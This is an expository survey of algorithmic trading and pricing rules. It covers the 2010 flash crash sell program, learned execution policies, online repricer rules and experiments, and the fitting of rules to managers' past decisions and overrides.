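On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

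At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company used an execution algorithm with a participation rule, which was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to Financial Planning, the trader had picked the rule from a pull-down menu.

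The company had sold a similar amount within the previous year, combining manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May the whole program took about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute.

Under the rule, the program sold more when volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more selling. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if 50,000 did, it would aim to sell 4,500. But volume can rise without more buyers who want to keep what they buy. Two traders who pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times add 10,000 to the volume, and so 900 to the program's next target, although neither ends up holding more contracts than before.

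High-frequency traders, firms that trade very rapidly and rarely hold positions for long, probably bought the first contracts the program sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they were selling to reduce their holdings, and volume rose. The program responded by selling faster, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the orders it had already sent. The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. High-frequency firms then began trading with one another, and in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Standing bids had by then fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

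At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose. The program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts, sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51.

Either missing condition would have changed its behaviour. At the pace of the earlier sale, the program would have sold a little over 3,000 contracts by 2:45. An instruction to stop after a 2% fall within five minutes would have halted it before the lowest prices. (A later section deals with controls outside the algorithm, including those that failed at the trading firm Knight Capital.)

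How far the program caused the fall is disputed. The official report did not name the seller, but Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010) used internal exchange documents to identify it as Waddell & Reed. The company argued, in remarks carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, that the E-Mini had risen during its trade and that the gap between bids and offers had widened for less than a second.

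CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, defended the orders too. It said that they made up less than 9% of volume while the program ran and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the company sold more than half its contracts as the market rallied. The share of sales may have been below 5% because the rule relied on the previous minute's volume, and such a rule falls behind when volume grows quickly. CME Group also described the 9% target as a way of adapting to the market's liquidity. The regulators' main objection is that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market.

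The two sides also measure the program against different totals. CME Group's percentages use all trades, including contracts that high-frequency firms passed among themselves. The regulators looked at net selling by investors who were reducing their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45 these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while their counterparts bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, over two-fifths of the net selling. Without it, net selling would have been smaller than net buying, if everyone else had traded as they did. That is a large assumption on such a day, but the net figures are a better guide to pressure on the price than a share of total volume. They don't explain why the price recovered while the program was selling faster than before, at roughly 7,000 contracts a minute. The return of buyers must have mattered at least as much as the program's speed.

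Others put more weight on the state of the market. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that keeps prices in line between markets. INSEAD Knowledge recounts that the shares for which arbitrage broke down first also crashed first. The paper adds that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for a large seller in a single venue, who is left with only that venue's buyers. In 2015 the CFTC said that another futures trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the disturbance. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported that the exchange was willing to look at new information.

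### Execution policies learned by reinforcement learning

A learned policy can respond to far more of what happens during the day than a short written rule can. Researchers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, called the reward, and adjusts its fitted numbers to favour actions that lead to higher scores. *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution* built on the written schedule in this way as early as 2014.

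For the share sale, a round of training starts with 100,000 simulated shares. In each interval, the program reads inputs such as the time and shares left, the gap between bids and offers, and the quantities in the order book, then chooses how much to sell. A simulator calculates the price, and the program receives its reward. After many thousands of simulated days, the developer can freeze the program's parameters and use it as an execution algorithm.

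The reward replaces the formula. A reward that matches the Almgren-Chriss objective would credit each slice of n shares with n(P − P₀), where P is the price received and P₀ the price at the start, and subtract λσ²τx² for the x shares still unsold. For a fixed schedule, the expected sum of these rewards is the negative of the quantity that Almgren and Chriss minimise.

With this reward, a policy trained in a simulator built on the Almgren-Chriss random walk and linear impact could not beat the sinh schedule, which is already optimal under those assumptions. A learned policy can outperform that schedule only by using something the model omits or by exploiting an error in the simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), a neural network was trained without any knowledge of how prices respond to its orders. The simulated price tended to bounce back when selling paused,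 and the learned strategy used pauses to benefit from this. Its benchmark was TWAP, which is the Almgren-Chriss solution for a risk-neutral seller only when prices don't bounce back in this way.

Almgren and Chriss calculate that the profit from predictable price patterns is small and does not increase with the size of the order, while impact costs grow with it. A percentage improvement on a small order may therefore shrink on a large one.

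The simulator also has to include the program's own effect on prices. If it only replays old prices, a sale of 100,000 shares leaves the next price unchanged, and the program learns to underestimate the cost of large orders. *RL-Exec* (2025) warns that many reported gains come from such replays, from comparisons with weak rules, or from studies that don't test their results day by day. It adds price impact to its own replays of bitcoin trading and reports beating TWAP and a VWAP-like rule under identical fees and timing. The VWAP-like rule divides the order according to quantities in the order book instead of traded volume, so the result doesn't establish an advantage over an ordinary VWAP program.

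*TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov and Badii, 2026) uses a wider set of comparisons: TWAP, VWAP, the Almgren-Chriss schedule and three standard reinforcement-learning methods. Its simulator combines recorded order-book data with Almgren-Chriss impact, and the paper reports that its policy consistently lowers the average shortfall with competitive variance. A cautious Almgren-Chriss schedule accepts a higher average cost to reduce risk, so a policy could beat it on average simply by taking more risk. If the Almgren-Chriss account of impact is wrong for a particular share, the learned policy inherits the error, but has no explicit η that a reader could find and correct. The paper also finds that the method of experimenting during training affects the outcome, and that fixed amounts of random variation work poorly when liquidity changes. These studies measure performance in simulation, which is weaker evidence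 than a comparison on live orders, where other traders can react.

A principal that uses such a policy can still specify the size of the order, the deadline, what to do with leftover shares, the inputs and the reward. It can also set λ, but no formula now converts λ into a schedule, so it has to measure the effect by running the policy on test days. These could include 6 May 2010. A policy trained only on calm days will also produce an order in a collapsing market, but its training gives no reason to trust that order.

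The principal can also limit each step, as Zaznov and Badii do by capping the policy's share of volume. The effect of such a cap depends on the quantity it is based on. A cap on the share of traded volume loosens when trading speeds up, and a 9% cap would have permitted everything the sell program aimed to do in 2010. A cap based on a share of the standing bids would instead have tightened by more than 99% between the morning of the sale and 2:45 that afternoon.

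## Pricing rules that sellers write for their software

An online seller may have thousands of products and has to reconsider a product's price whenever a competitor changes theirs. Many sellers leave this to a repricer, software that changes their prices by rules, usually in response to competitors' prices. Most of these rules are written out and short enough to read in a minute. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that written rules remain far more common in online retail than programs that learn prices by trial and error, which a later section covers.

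### What a repricing rule contains

When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon and similar platforms feature one offer, often the cheapest, in a space called the Buy Box. A repricing rule therefore needs a starting price, a response for when the seller holds the Buy Box, another for when it doesn't, and bounds on the price. A shop that pays $20 for a kettle might write:

- Start at $35.
- While holding the Buy Box, keep the price.
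- After losing it, charge one cent less than the competitor who has it.
- Stay between $24 and $40.

The last line is incomplete. If a competitor drops to $23.50, the third line sets the price at $23.49, which is below the floor. The shop could wait at $24, leave its price where it was, or go back up to $40 and hope that the competitor follows. Which of these it does can double the average price, as a worked example below shows.

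The commercial tool Repricer.com gives sellers who hold the Buy Box four options: reprice up or down, reprice only upwards, raise the price proactively, or do nothing. Amazon's free tool offers ready-made rules that work within a minimum and maximum price the seller sets.

A pricing rule that a seller writes leaves the software no discretion. But the rule's main input is a competitor's price, which may come from a rule that somebody else wrote, so a seller can read their own rule in full and still not know what price it will produce.

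### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reproduces Eisen's account of what he saw when he kept checking the page.

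Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), an increase of 27% a day. Soon after Eisen started watching, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would take it to about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak he recorded on 18 April. At the same rate, a book priced at $135 would reach that peak in 51 days.

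Each rule could make sense on its own, but together they caused trouble. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to sell the book for enough to cover buying it elsewhere. If one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*. The prices grow without end if *ab* is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1, so a seller needs a floor as well as a ceiling. If bordeebook had set a ceiling of $200, its price would have stopped there and profnath's would have settled at $199.66.

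On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, its next price would have been $134.74 and prices would have started climbing again.

Eisen doubted that he had found the only such spiral. Fortune (2020) later listed competing pricing programs as one of four likely reasons for absurd prices online.

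### Rules that react faster than a competitor can

A pricing rule can raise prices while working as its owner intended, unlike a rule that prices a book at $23 million, which the seller has good reason to fix. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study a market in which some firms can change prices more often than others and can base their prices on those of competitors. They find that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, make them differ more between firms, and increase the effect of mergers on prices. An earlier draft, Brown and MacKay (2019), used hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found evidence that the retailers had different pricing technologies.

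A small example shows how speed matters. Two shops have no costs. Each sells 120 units a week, minus 20 for every dollar of its own price, plus 10 for every dollar of the other shop's price. If both set prices at the same time each Monday, and each picks its most profitable price given the other's, each charges $4 and earns $320 a week.

Now suppose that one shop installs a repricer that responds within minutes. The shop programs it to charge $3 plus a quarter of the other shop's price, which is the shop's best reply to any price the other sets. The slower shop then has less reason to cut its price, because the faster shop will immediately cut too and keep some of the customers the slower one would otherwise have won. The slower shop's best price rises to $4.29, and the faster shop charges $4.07. Both shops earn more than before, about $321 for the slower and $332 for the faster.

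If the faster shop's rule simply matched the slower shop's price, the slower shop would do best to charge $6, the price a single owner of both shops would choose. It would do this without any agreement, as long as it knew the faster shop would match.

The matching rule also requires the faster shop not to undercut. When the slower shop charges $6, the faster one could increase that week's profit from $360 to $405 by charging $4.50. A manager who sets prices by hand might do so, and a competitor would expect it. If a fixed rule sets the price, the competitor can more easily believe that the faster shop will match. The rule therefore raises prices partly because the slower shop can read it. If the slower shop had no idea how the repricer would respond, it would have no reason to charge $6.

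Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the level that one-shot competition between the same firms would produce, which is $4 here. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that supracompetitive prices without collusion are a distinct harm to consumers, one that most work on pricing algorithms had overlooked because it concentrated on collusion. (A later section covers what antitrust law can do about it.)

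### An experiment with six dashboards

The two-shop example assumes that sellers choose their rules well. To find out which rules people write, Hillenbrand, Normann, Potarca and Werner recruited participants online in December 2025 and analysed the choices of 966 of them, in 483 pairs. Each participant used a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers to write a rule that competed against the other participant's.

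Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the goods cost nothing to make. In each period, the seller with the lower price held the Buy Box and sold one unit, with a coin toss deciding ties. After the first period, the two sellers' rules took turns changing their prices. Each game lasted 50 periods, during which nobody could edit a rule. Each pair played five games and could rewrite their rules between games. Participants earned a fixed fee plus £1.50 for each point of average profit per period in one randomly chosen game.

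Each seller earns an average of 1 per period if both always charge 2, the competitive price, and 5 if both always charge 10. Hillenbrand and colleagues worked out all 67,068 distinct strategies that the dashboard allowed and played every one against every other. They found that any price from 2 to 10 was sustainable, meaning that two sellers could both charge it throughout and neither could gain by switching to another rule. Sustaining a price above 2 requires a rule such as "keep the price after winning the Buy Box, match the competitor after losing it". If a competitor undercuts a seller using this rule, the seller soon matches the lower price, and the price never goes back up.

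The results for a few simple pairs of rules can be worked out by hand. The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices, and the table gives its average when both sellers use the same rule.

| Rule used by both sellers | Both start at 4 | Both start at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undercut by 1, and stay at 2 on reaching it | 2.06 | 2.72 |
| Undercut by 1, but go back to 10 instead of below 2 | 5.00 | 5.40 |
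| Keep the price after winning, match after losing | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The first two rules differ only in what happens at the floor, but the average price is roughly twice as high under the second. Under the third rule, the final price depends only on the starting prices, because the rule never raises a price. If one seller starts at 4 and the other at 10, both end up at 4.

Participants in all six groups could build any of these rules, but the groups saw different material alongside the dashboard. The baseline group had only the dashboard, and a second group could also consult a neutral chatbot. The other four groups read a warning that aggressive price-cutting can start a race to the bottom. One of the four received only this warning, and another also had a chatbot instructed to steer participants towards higher profits. Another of the four could choose from three ready-made rules (undercut,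 match, or undercut and then reset to the maximum). The last group could adopt a single recommended rule with one click: start at 10 and then always match the other seller.

| Dashboard | Average price | Change from baseline | Rules of the matching type | Change when facing baseline rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.43 | | 8.1% | |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | +0.09 | 6.5% | −0.05 |
| Warning | 4.13 | +0.70 | 12.4% | +0.33 |
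| Warning and steering chatbot | 4.15 | +0.72 | 6.5% | +0.36 |
| Warning and menu | 4.26 | +0.83 | 23.3% | +0.30 |
| Warning and one-click matching | 5.28 | +1.85 | 40.0% | +0.63 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the two for the neutral chatbot. The steering chatbot added no measurable effect to that of the written warning, and 35% of the people who had it never sent it a message. The menu also did no better than the warning alone, probably because it made undercutting as easy to choose as matching.

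The warning also included advice to start near the maximum price, match the other seller's price after losing the Buy Box, and consider raising the price after winning it, along with a statement that the other seller had the same information. The experiment can't separate the effect of the general message from the effects of the specific advice or the reassurance about the other seller.

### Starting price and leniency

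Hillenbrand and colleagues trace the higher prices to two features of the rules, the starting price and leniency. For the starting price, they use the lower of the two sellers' starting prices. For leniency, they average the prices that each seller's rule sets across the situations it can reach, rescale that average from 0 (always the minimum) to 1 (always the maximum), and multiply the two sellers' scores.

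The dashboard a pair used explains, on its own, about 6% of the variation in prices. Adding the starting price raises this to 30%, and adding leniency raises it to 48%. Controlling for the starting price reduces the one-click dashboard's effect from 1.85 to a statistically insignificant 0.23, so the dashboards seem to have worked largely by getting people to start higher. A high start raised prices more when both rules were lenient, as in the hand-worked table, where starting at 10 instead of 4 adds 6 points for a pair of matching rules but only 0.66 for a pair that undercuts to the floor. Starting prices and leniency were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between dashboards.

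The last column of the dashboard table shows whether the effects depended on both sellers getting the same advice. The researchers took the rules that participants wrote for the first game and ran each one against every baseline participant's rule. The one-click dashboard then raised prices by 0.63, about a third of its original effect, and the warning raised them by 0.33, a little under half of its original effect. Some drop was inevitable, since the lower price makes the sale and one lenient seller can't do much against a determined undercutter. But a seller who adopts such a rule still raises the market price a little, even if the competitor uses a different tool and has never read the advice. The paper acknowledges that participants didn't know about the rematching. Someone who expected to face a stranger with different advice might have written a tougher rule.

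The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to real shops. The participants were not professional sellers, although the paper argues that small online sellers face much the same task. They had ten minutes to write the first rule and five for each later one. Each faced a single competitor, and buyers always paid the lower price, however high it was. High prices would be harder to sustain with more competitors or with customers who refused to pay them. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because repricing companies such as Aura, which warns of a "race to the bottom", give their customers similar advice. These companies have an interest in higher prices because profitable customers keep paying for subscriptions. Platforms that take a commission on sales also have an interest in higher prices.

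Anyone could read the rules in this experiment and find nothing suspicious. "Start at 10, then match" treats price increases and cuts alike, so regulators who look for lopsided features could miss it. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's rent-setting software applied a new price at once if it was higher, but used an average of past prices if it was lower. A proposed settlement would require the feature to work the same way in both directions. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this standard may be too narrow, since the rules they studied would meet it and still raised prices.

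### Rules chosen by language models

The same researchers gave the baseline dashboard to three language models and told each to maximise its own average profit. Each model chose a complete rule before the game and could revise it only between games. The agents in a later section set each price themselves.

Llama 3.3, an older Meta model that also powered the chatbots, produced lower prices than the human baseline. The two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, came out in February 2026. The researchers ran each with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working at length before it answers. GLM-5 with reasoning on produced the highest prices of any group, human or machine. Most models settled on matching rules with high starting prices, especially with reasoning on.

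Prices depended heavily on the opponent. Across 75 pairs that mixed all the models and modes, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the human baseline. In the 15 pairs where both sides used reasoning, it was 5.20, about the same as for people with the one-click dashboard. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the models reached this level without any advice about price wars. They could also have done so without intending to collude, because in this game starting high and matching is close to the best reply to a competitor who does the same. A model that is better at working out the game may be more likely to find this strategy.

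### Algorithms written by contractors

Some firms commission a pricing program instead of entering settings in a dashboard. For *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, Ershov and Lyons (2025) collected pricing algorithms from a language model and from freelance programmers on Upwork. On average, the algorithms from both sources were less sophisticated than the self-learning ones in the theoretical literature.

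Under a trial plan in the AEA RCT Registry that matches this study, researchers would hire 300 beginner programmers, for at most $50 each, to write pricing algorithms. The programmers would get a year of simulated daily data on the firm's prices, sales and costs, a competitor's prices, and some market conditions. A third would get only the job instructions. Another third would also read a reminder that people buy less when prices rise and that the algorithm should take this into account. The rest would read that antitrust authorities may inspect pricing algorithms for signs of coordination.

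Ershov and Lyons report that a prompt about basic economics helped the human programmers write algorithms that set prices closer to competitive levels. They found that the greatest risk of supracompetitive prices came from a misspecified demand model, which wrongly estimates how sales respond to price.

Ordinary sales data can easily lead to the mistake that the reminder in the trial plan rules out. Suppose a shop sells 40 kettles a day at $15 on weekdays and 48 a day at $18 at weekends, when more people are shopping. A program that ignored the day of the week would fit a line on which sales rise with price. It would then keep raising the price until it reached its ceiling, if it had one.

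But an estimate can have the right sign and still be badly wrong. Suppose each kettle costs the shop $10, and every extra dollar on the price actually loses it four weekday sales. Its best weekday price is then $17.50, which earns a profit of $225 a day. If the program estimates that an extra dollar loses only two sales, it will charge $22.50, sell 10 kettles and earn $125, less than the $200 the shop was making at $15. The higher price also leaves customers worse off. The program may be perfectly readable, but a reader can't tell that this one coefficient is wrong without going back to the data. A firm that can't check the estimate itself could ask the contractor to vary the price at random for a few weeks and compare the sales with the forecast.

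### Prices after sellers adopt repricers

Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) uses e-commerce data to compare prices before and after sellers start using a repricer, a tool that makes it easy to undercut a competitor by a cent. The sellers seem to have used it to undercut competitors, at least at first: they cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

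Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow, much like the second rule in the hand-worked table. Aura sells one as an "Oscillation Strategy", and Alpha Repricer calls its version "Yo-Yo Repricing". Musolff finds that they work when there are few competitors. After a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. If a market went through both changes, the rise would almost exactly cancel the earlier fall, though the two estimates may not apply to the same products. The model that best fits Musolff's data implies that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price.

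Resetting was still relatively rare in these data, even among products with at least one seller who used a repricer. How common it becomes may depend on which ready-made rules software companies offer. Participants in the dashboard experiment seldom built a resetting rule on their own, but when it was one of three ready-made options, it made up 30% of their choices.

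## Turning unwritten practice into a rule

A seller has to settle on a rule before filling in a repricer's dashboard, but in many organisations nobody has ever done so. A buyer who has ordered kettles for fifteen years might check the stock on Monday and order 70. If a colleague asks why not 80, she says 80 seemed like a lot. When the company wants software to place the orders, it has a long record of her decisions but no rule for the software to follow.

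E. H. Bowman proposed a way round this in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), starting from production and employment schedules. He took a rule's coefficients from managers' own past decisions, rather than deriving the rule from a model of what each decision costs, and tried the idea on half a dozen cases. The analyst picks the quantities that the manager seems to respond to, assumes a form for the rule, and estimates its coefficients from the record, usually by regression. The company then applies the fitted rule every time.

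### Six Mondays of orders

Suppose the company records only the stock on hand, and the analyst assumes the order equals *a* − *b* × stock. The table shows six past weeks, two at each stock level.

| Stock on Monday | Order in one week | Order in another week | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The line with the smallest total squared error runs through the average order at each stock level, so the fitted rule is to order 100 − stock. The buyer tends to fill the shelf up to 100 kettles, though she may never have thought of it that way, and each week she orders 10 more or 10 fewer than the rule gives.

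If 100 is the right level and her deviations from it come from her mood, the rule gives the right order every week, which she never does. The analyst built the rule only from her orders, but it is more accurate than she is because averaging them cancels out her inconsistency.

Averaging can't cancel her tendency to order too many. If the right level is 90, the rule orders 10 kettles too many each Monday. She orders 20 too many in half the weeks and the right number in the other half, so the rule still has the smaller average squared error (100 against 200). But it will repeat her average error for as long as the company uses it.

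Her deviations could also be the best part of her work. Suppose a landlord who furnishes flats phones her before he buys in bulk. She orders 10 more than her average when he has called and 10 fewer when he hasn't, and she is right every time. Now the rule misses by 10 every week. The six orders are the same in both stories, so the company has to look at what sold afterwards. (If the shelf emptied, it also has to guess what would have sold.)

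Let *u* be the buyer's deviation from the fitted rule in a given week, *β* the rule's constant error, and *v* the amount by which the right order differs from the rule once *β* is removed. The buyer's average squared error is *β*² + E(*u* − *v*)², and the rule's is *β*² + E(*v*²). The rule has the smaller error when E(*uv*) is less than half of E(*u*²). Roughly, if she orders 10 kettles above the rule and the right order is on average less than 5 above it, the company should use the rule. A buyer with some real knowledge can still order less accurately than a rule fitted to her own orders if her deviations contain enough noise.

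Bowman theorised that managers decide well on average but inconsistently. *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* tested this on production planning at an electronics firm. When the manager knew little about future sales, as in his initial plans, a rule based on his average behaviour did considerably better than his actual plans. *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* used a competitive business game. Rules fitted to the players' decisions matched them well, but both inconsistency and bias varied with a player's rank, so a company that bases a rule on its managers' decisions should consider which managers to use.

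### What the experts contribute

Psychologists call the same method bootstrapping. They build a linear model of an expert's judgements, then use the model in place of the expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several kinds of model across five studies. The figures are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
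|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

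The models beat the judges in all five. But Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also tested models with random weights, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against, and these did about as well. Equal weights did better still, so the judges' own weights added little. Dawes argues that the experts' contribution is knowing which variables matter and in which direction. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression combining the coded features did.

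A company automating the kettle orders may therefore gain more by asking the buyer what she looks at than by estimating her weights to two decimal places. But these correlations don't show that her average order is right, because a judge who always guesses 10 too high has the same correlation as one who is never wrong. Dawes defends the measure for choices such as whom to admit, where only the ranking matters. With an order or a price, the level matters too.

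Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, the models of the officers 72%, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone 80%. Many of the financial ratios were badly skewed, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. If an analyst assumes the wrong form for the rule, a fairly ordinary decision-maker can seem impossible to replace.

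### Dealers who set loan rates

In US car lending, a lender quotes the dealer a rate for an approved loan and the dealer negotiates the final rate with the customer, usually profiting from the difference. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, 2015) analysed 2.1 million approved applications to one lender. On loans without a manufacturer's subsidy, dealers changed the lender's rate 60% of the time, raising it about twice as often as they lowered it.

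They estimated how customers would have responded to other rates. Without the dealers' adjustments, profit would have been 9% to 11% lower, depending on how one reconstructs the unadjusted rate. The dealers evidently knew something about their customers, but the clear gain came from the safest borrowers. In the riskiest of five tiers, where dealers tended to cut rates, the lender's own rates would have earned about 2% more.

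In the last twelve months of data, a central system that chose the most profitable rate for each loan would have earned 20% more than the dealers did. The dealers' adjustments added a lot of value to the existing price list, but adding them to the optimised rates would have raised the gain only to 20.6%.

These are estimates from a model of demand, and they depend on how it handles information that only the dealers had. Dealers charge eager customers more, so customers in the records seem hardly to care about the rate, as with the shop that charged more for kettles at weekends. For the safest borrowers, the uncorrected estimate was that a 1% increase in the rate cuts acceptances by 0.38%. Phillips and colleagues corrected for the dealers' information by using average rates on similar loans in other regions, which raised the estimate to 1.10%. The correction lowered the average "optimal" rate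 from around 30% to under 8%.

The same analysis of an online lender, where nobody negotiates, found no such distortion, which supports their explanation. They also had to assume that everyone would behave as before under the new rates. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied banks that did remove dealers' discretion and instead paid them a fixed percentage of the loan. Rates fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high ones. The banks lost market share where their rates had fallen and gained it where they had risen, the opposite of what one would expect if customers shopped for the lowest rate. Dealers influence which lender a customer uses, so a lender that changes how dealers earn money may not get the 20%.

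### Merchants and hotel managers who override software

A field experiment gives firmer evidence on overrides, though for a different decision. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with a car-parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has a short sales history, so what a merchant has heard from customers or suppliers counts for more.

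At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price most products and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that overrides can reduce profit, especially overrides whose poor results were predictable. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices, they did not use it for two months and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

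*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels whose managers received recommended prices from an outside company. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about four times as often as the manager's price, which changed about once a month. When managers did act, they mostly accepted the recommendation with a click. When they typed in their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a 0.72% change in the price.

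Garcia and colleagues explain this by the effort of changing a price. The company wants managers to act more often, so it exaggerates its recommendations by an estimated 20%, and managers discount them. In the fitted model, current practice reduces the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of that gain comes from changing prices more often. The managers seem to have quite precise information but don't often use it.

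Overrides that lose money on average may still be worth keeping. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall a pricing error that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A person who would catch one such error in five years might appear only to lose money in a six-month trial. A price floor would catch that error more cheaply, but only if someone had thought to set one.

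### Imitation learning on the same records

Imitation learning trains a program to reproduce recorded decisions, so it doesn't need the reward that reinforcement learning does. It works like Bowman's method but doesn't fix the form of the rule in advance. A neural network can learn that the buyer orders differently before holidays without being told to look for that pattern, but it can't learn to respond to the landlord's calls if nobody recorded them. At best it learns to rely on a stand-in, such as the time of the month when he usually phones, and continues to rely on it after he moves away.

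The network also reproduces systematic errors in the record. To protect customers from possible discrimination, several of the banks that Jiang and colleagues studied had removed dealers' discretion. A program trained to imitate the dealers' old rates could bring back any such discrimination. A program trained on the hotel managers' prices would learn to leave most prices alone, even though software can change prices with almost none of the effort that held the managers back.

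Some modern methods lose even the consistency that Bowman wanted. When the stock is 20, a program trained to minimise squared error orders 80 kettles, but one trained to reproduce the whole spread of past decisions and draw from it orders 90 half the time and 70 the other half. The second program copies the buyer's inconsistency along with her judgement, so the company should use the average or most probable decision rather than a random draw.

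Accuracy on old records can mislead as well. If the data include the size of the delivery van, which someone booked after the buyer placed her order, the program will predict her past orders well but be useless on Monday morning, when nobody has booked a van yet. Situations outside the records are another risk. Stock in the six weeks never exceeded 60, so if a cancelled promotion leaves 130 kettles on the shelf, the fitted line gives an order of −30, which is obviously wrong. A network might give 25, which looks reasonable, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

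### Having language models find the rule

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and this limits what interviews with experts can reveal. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model examples of how novice and expert maths tutors had answered pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write out the experts' decision steps. They compared these steps with three that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. A language model wrote better replies with the steps inferred from behaviour than with the interview steps. Novices who read the inferred steps also came closer to the experts' scores than novices who read the interview steps. Each group had 85 to 99 people.

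The study covered tutoring rather than purchasing, and the steps mainly captured how experts phrase their replies. The experts' replies also served as the standard, so we can't tell from the study whether the method would preserve an expert's mistakes. But unlike the fitted network, the method produces a rule in words, so a buyer who reads "fill the shelf to 100" can object that this ignores the landlord.

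Other unwritten knowledge consists of facts scattered among colleagues. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questioned simulated employees and reconstructed descriptions of database tables with 94.9% recall, often without reaching the person who had supplied the knowledge. Unlike these simulated employees, the buyer can't state what she knows when asked, because she has never formulated her rule.

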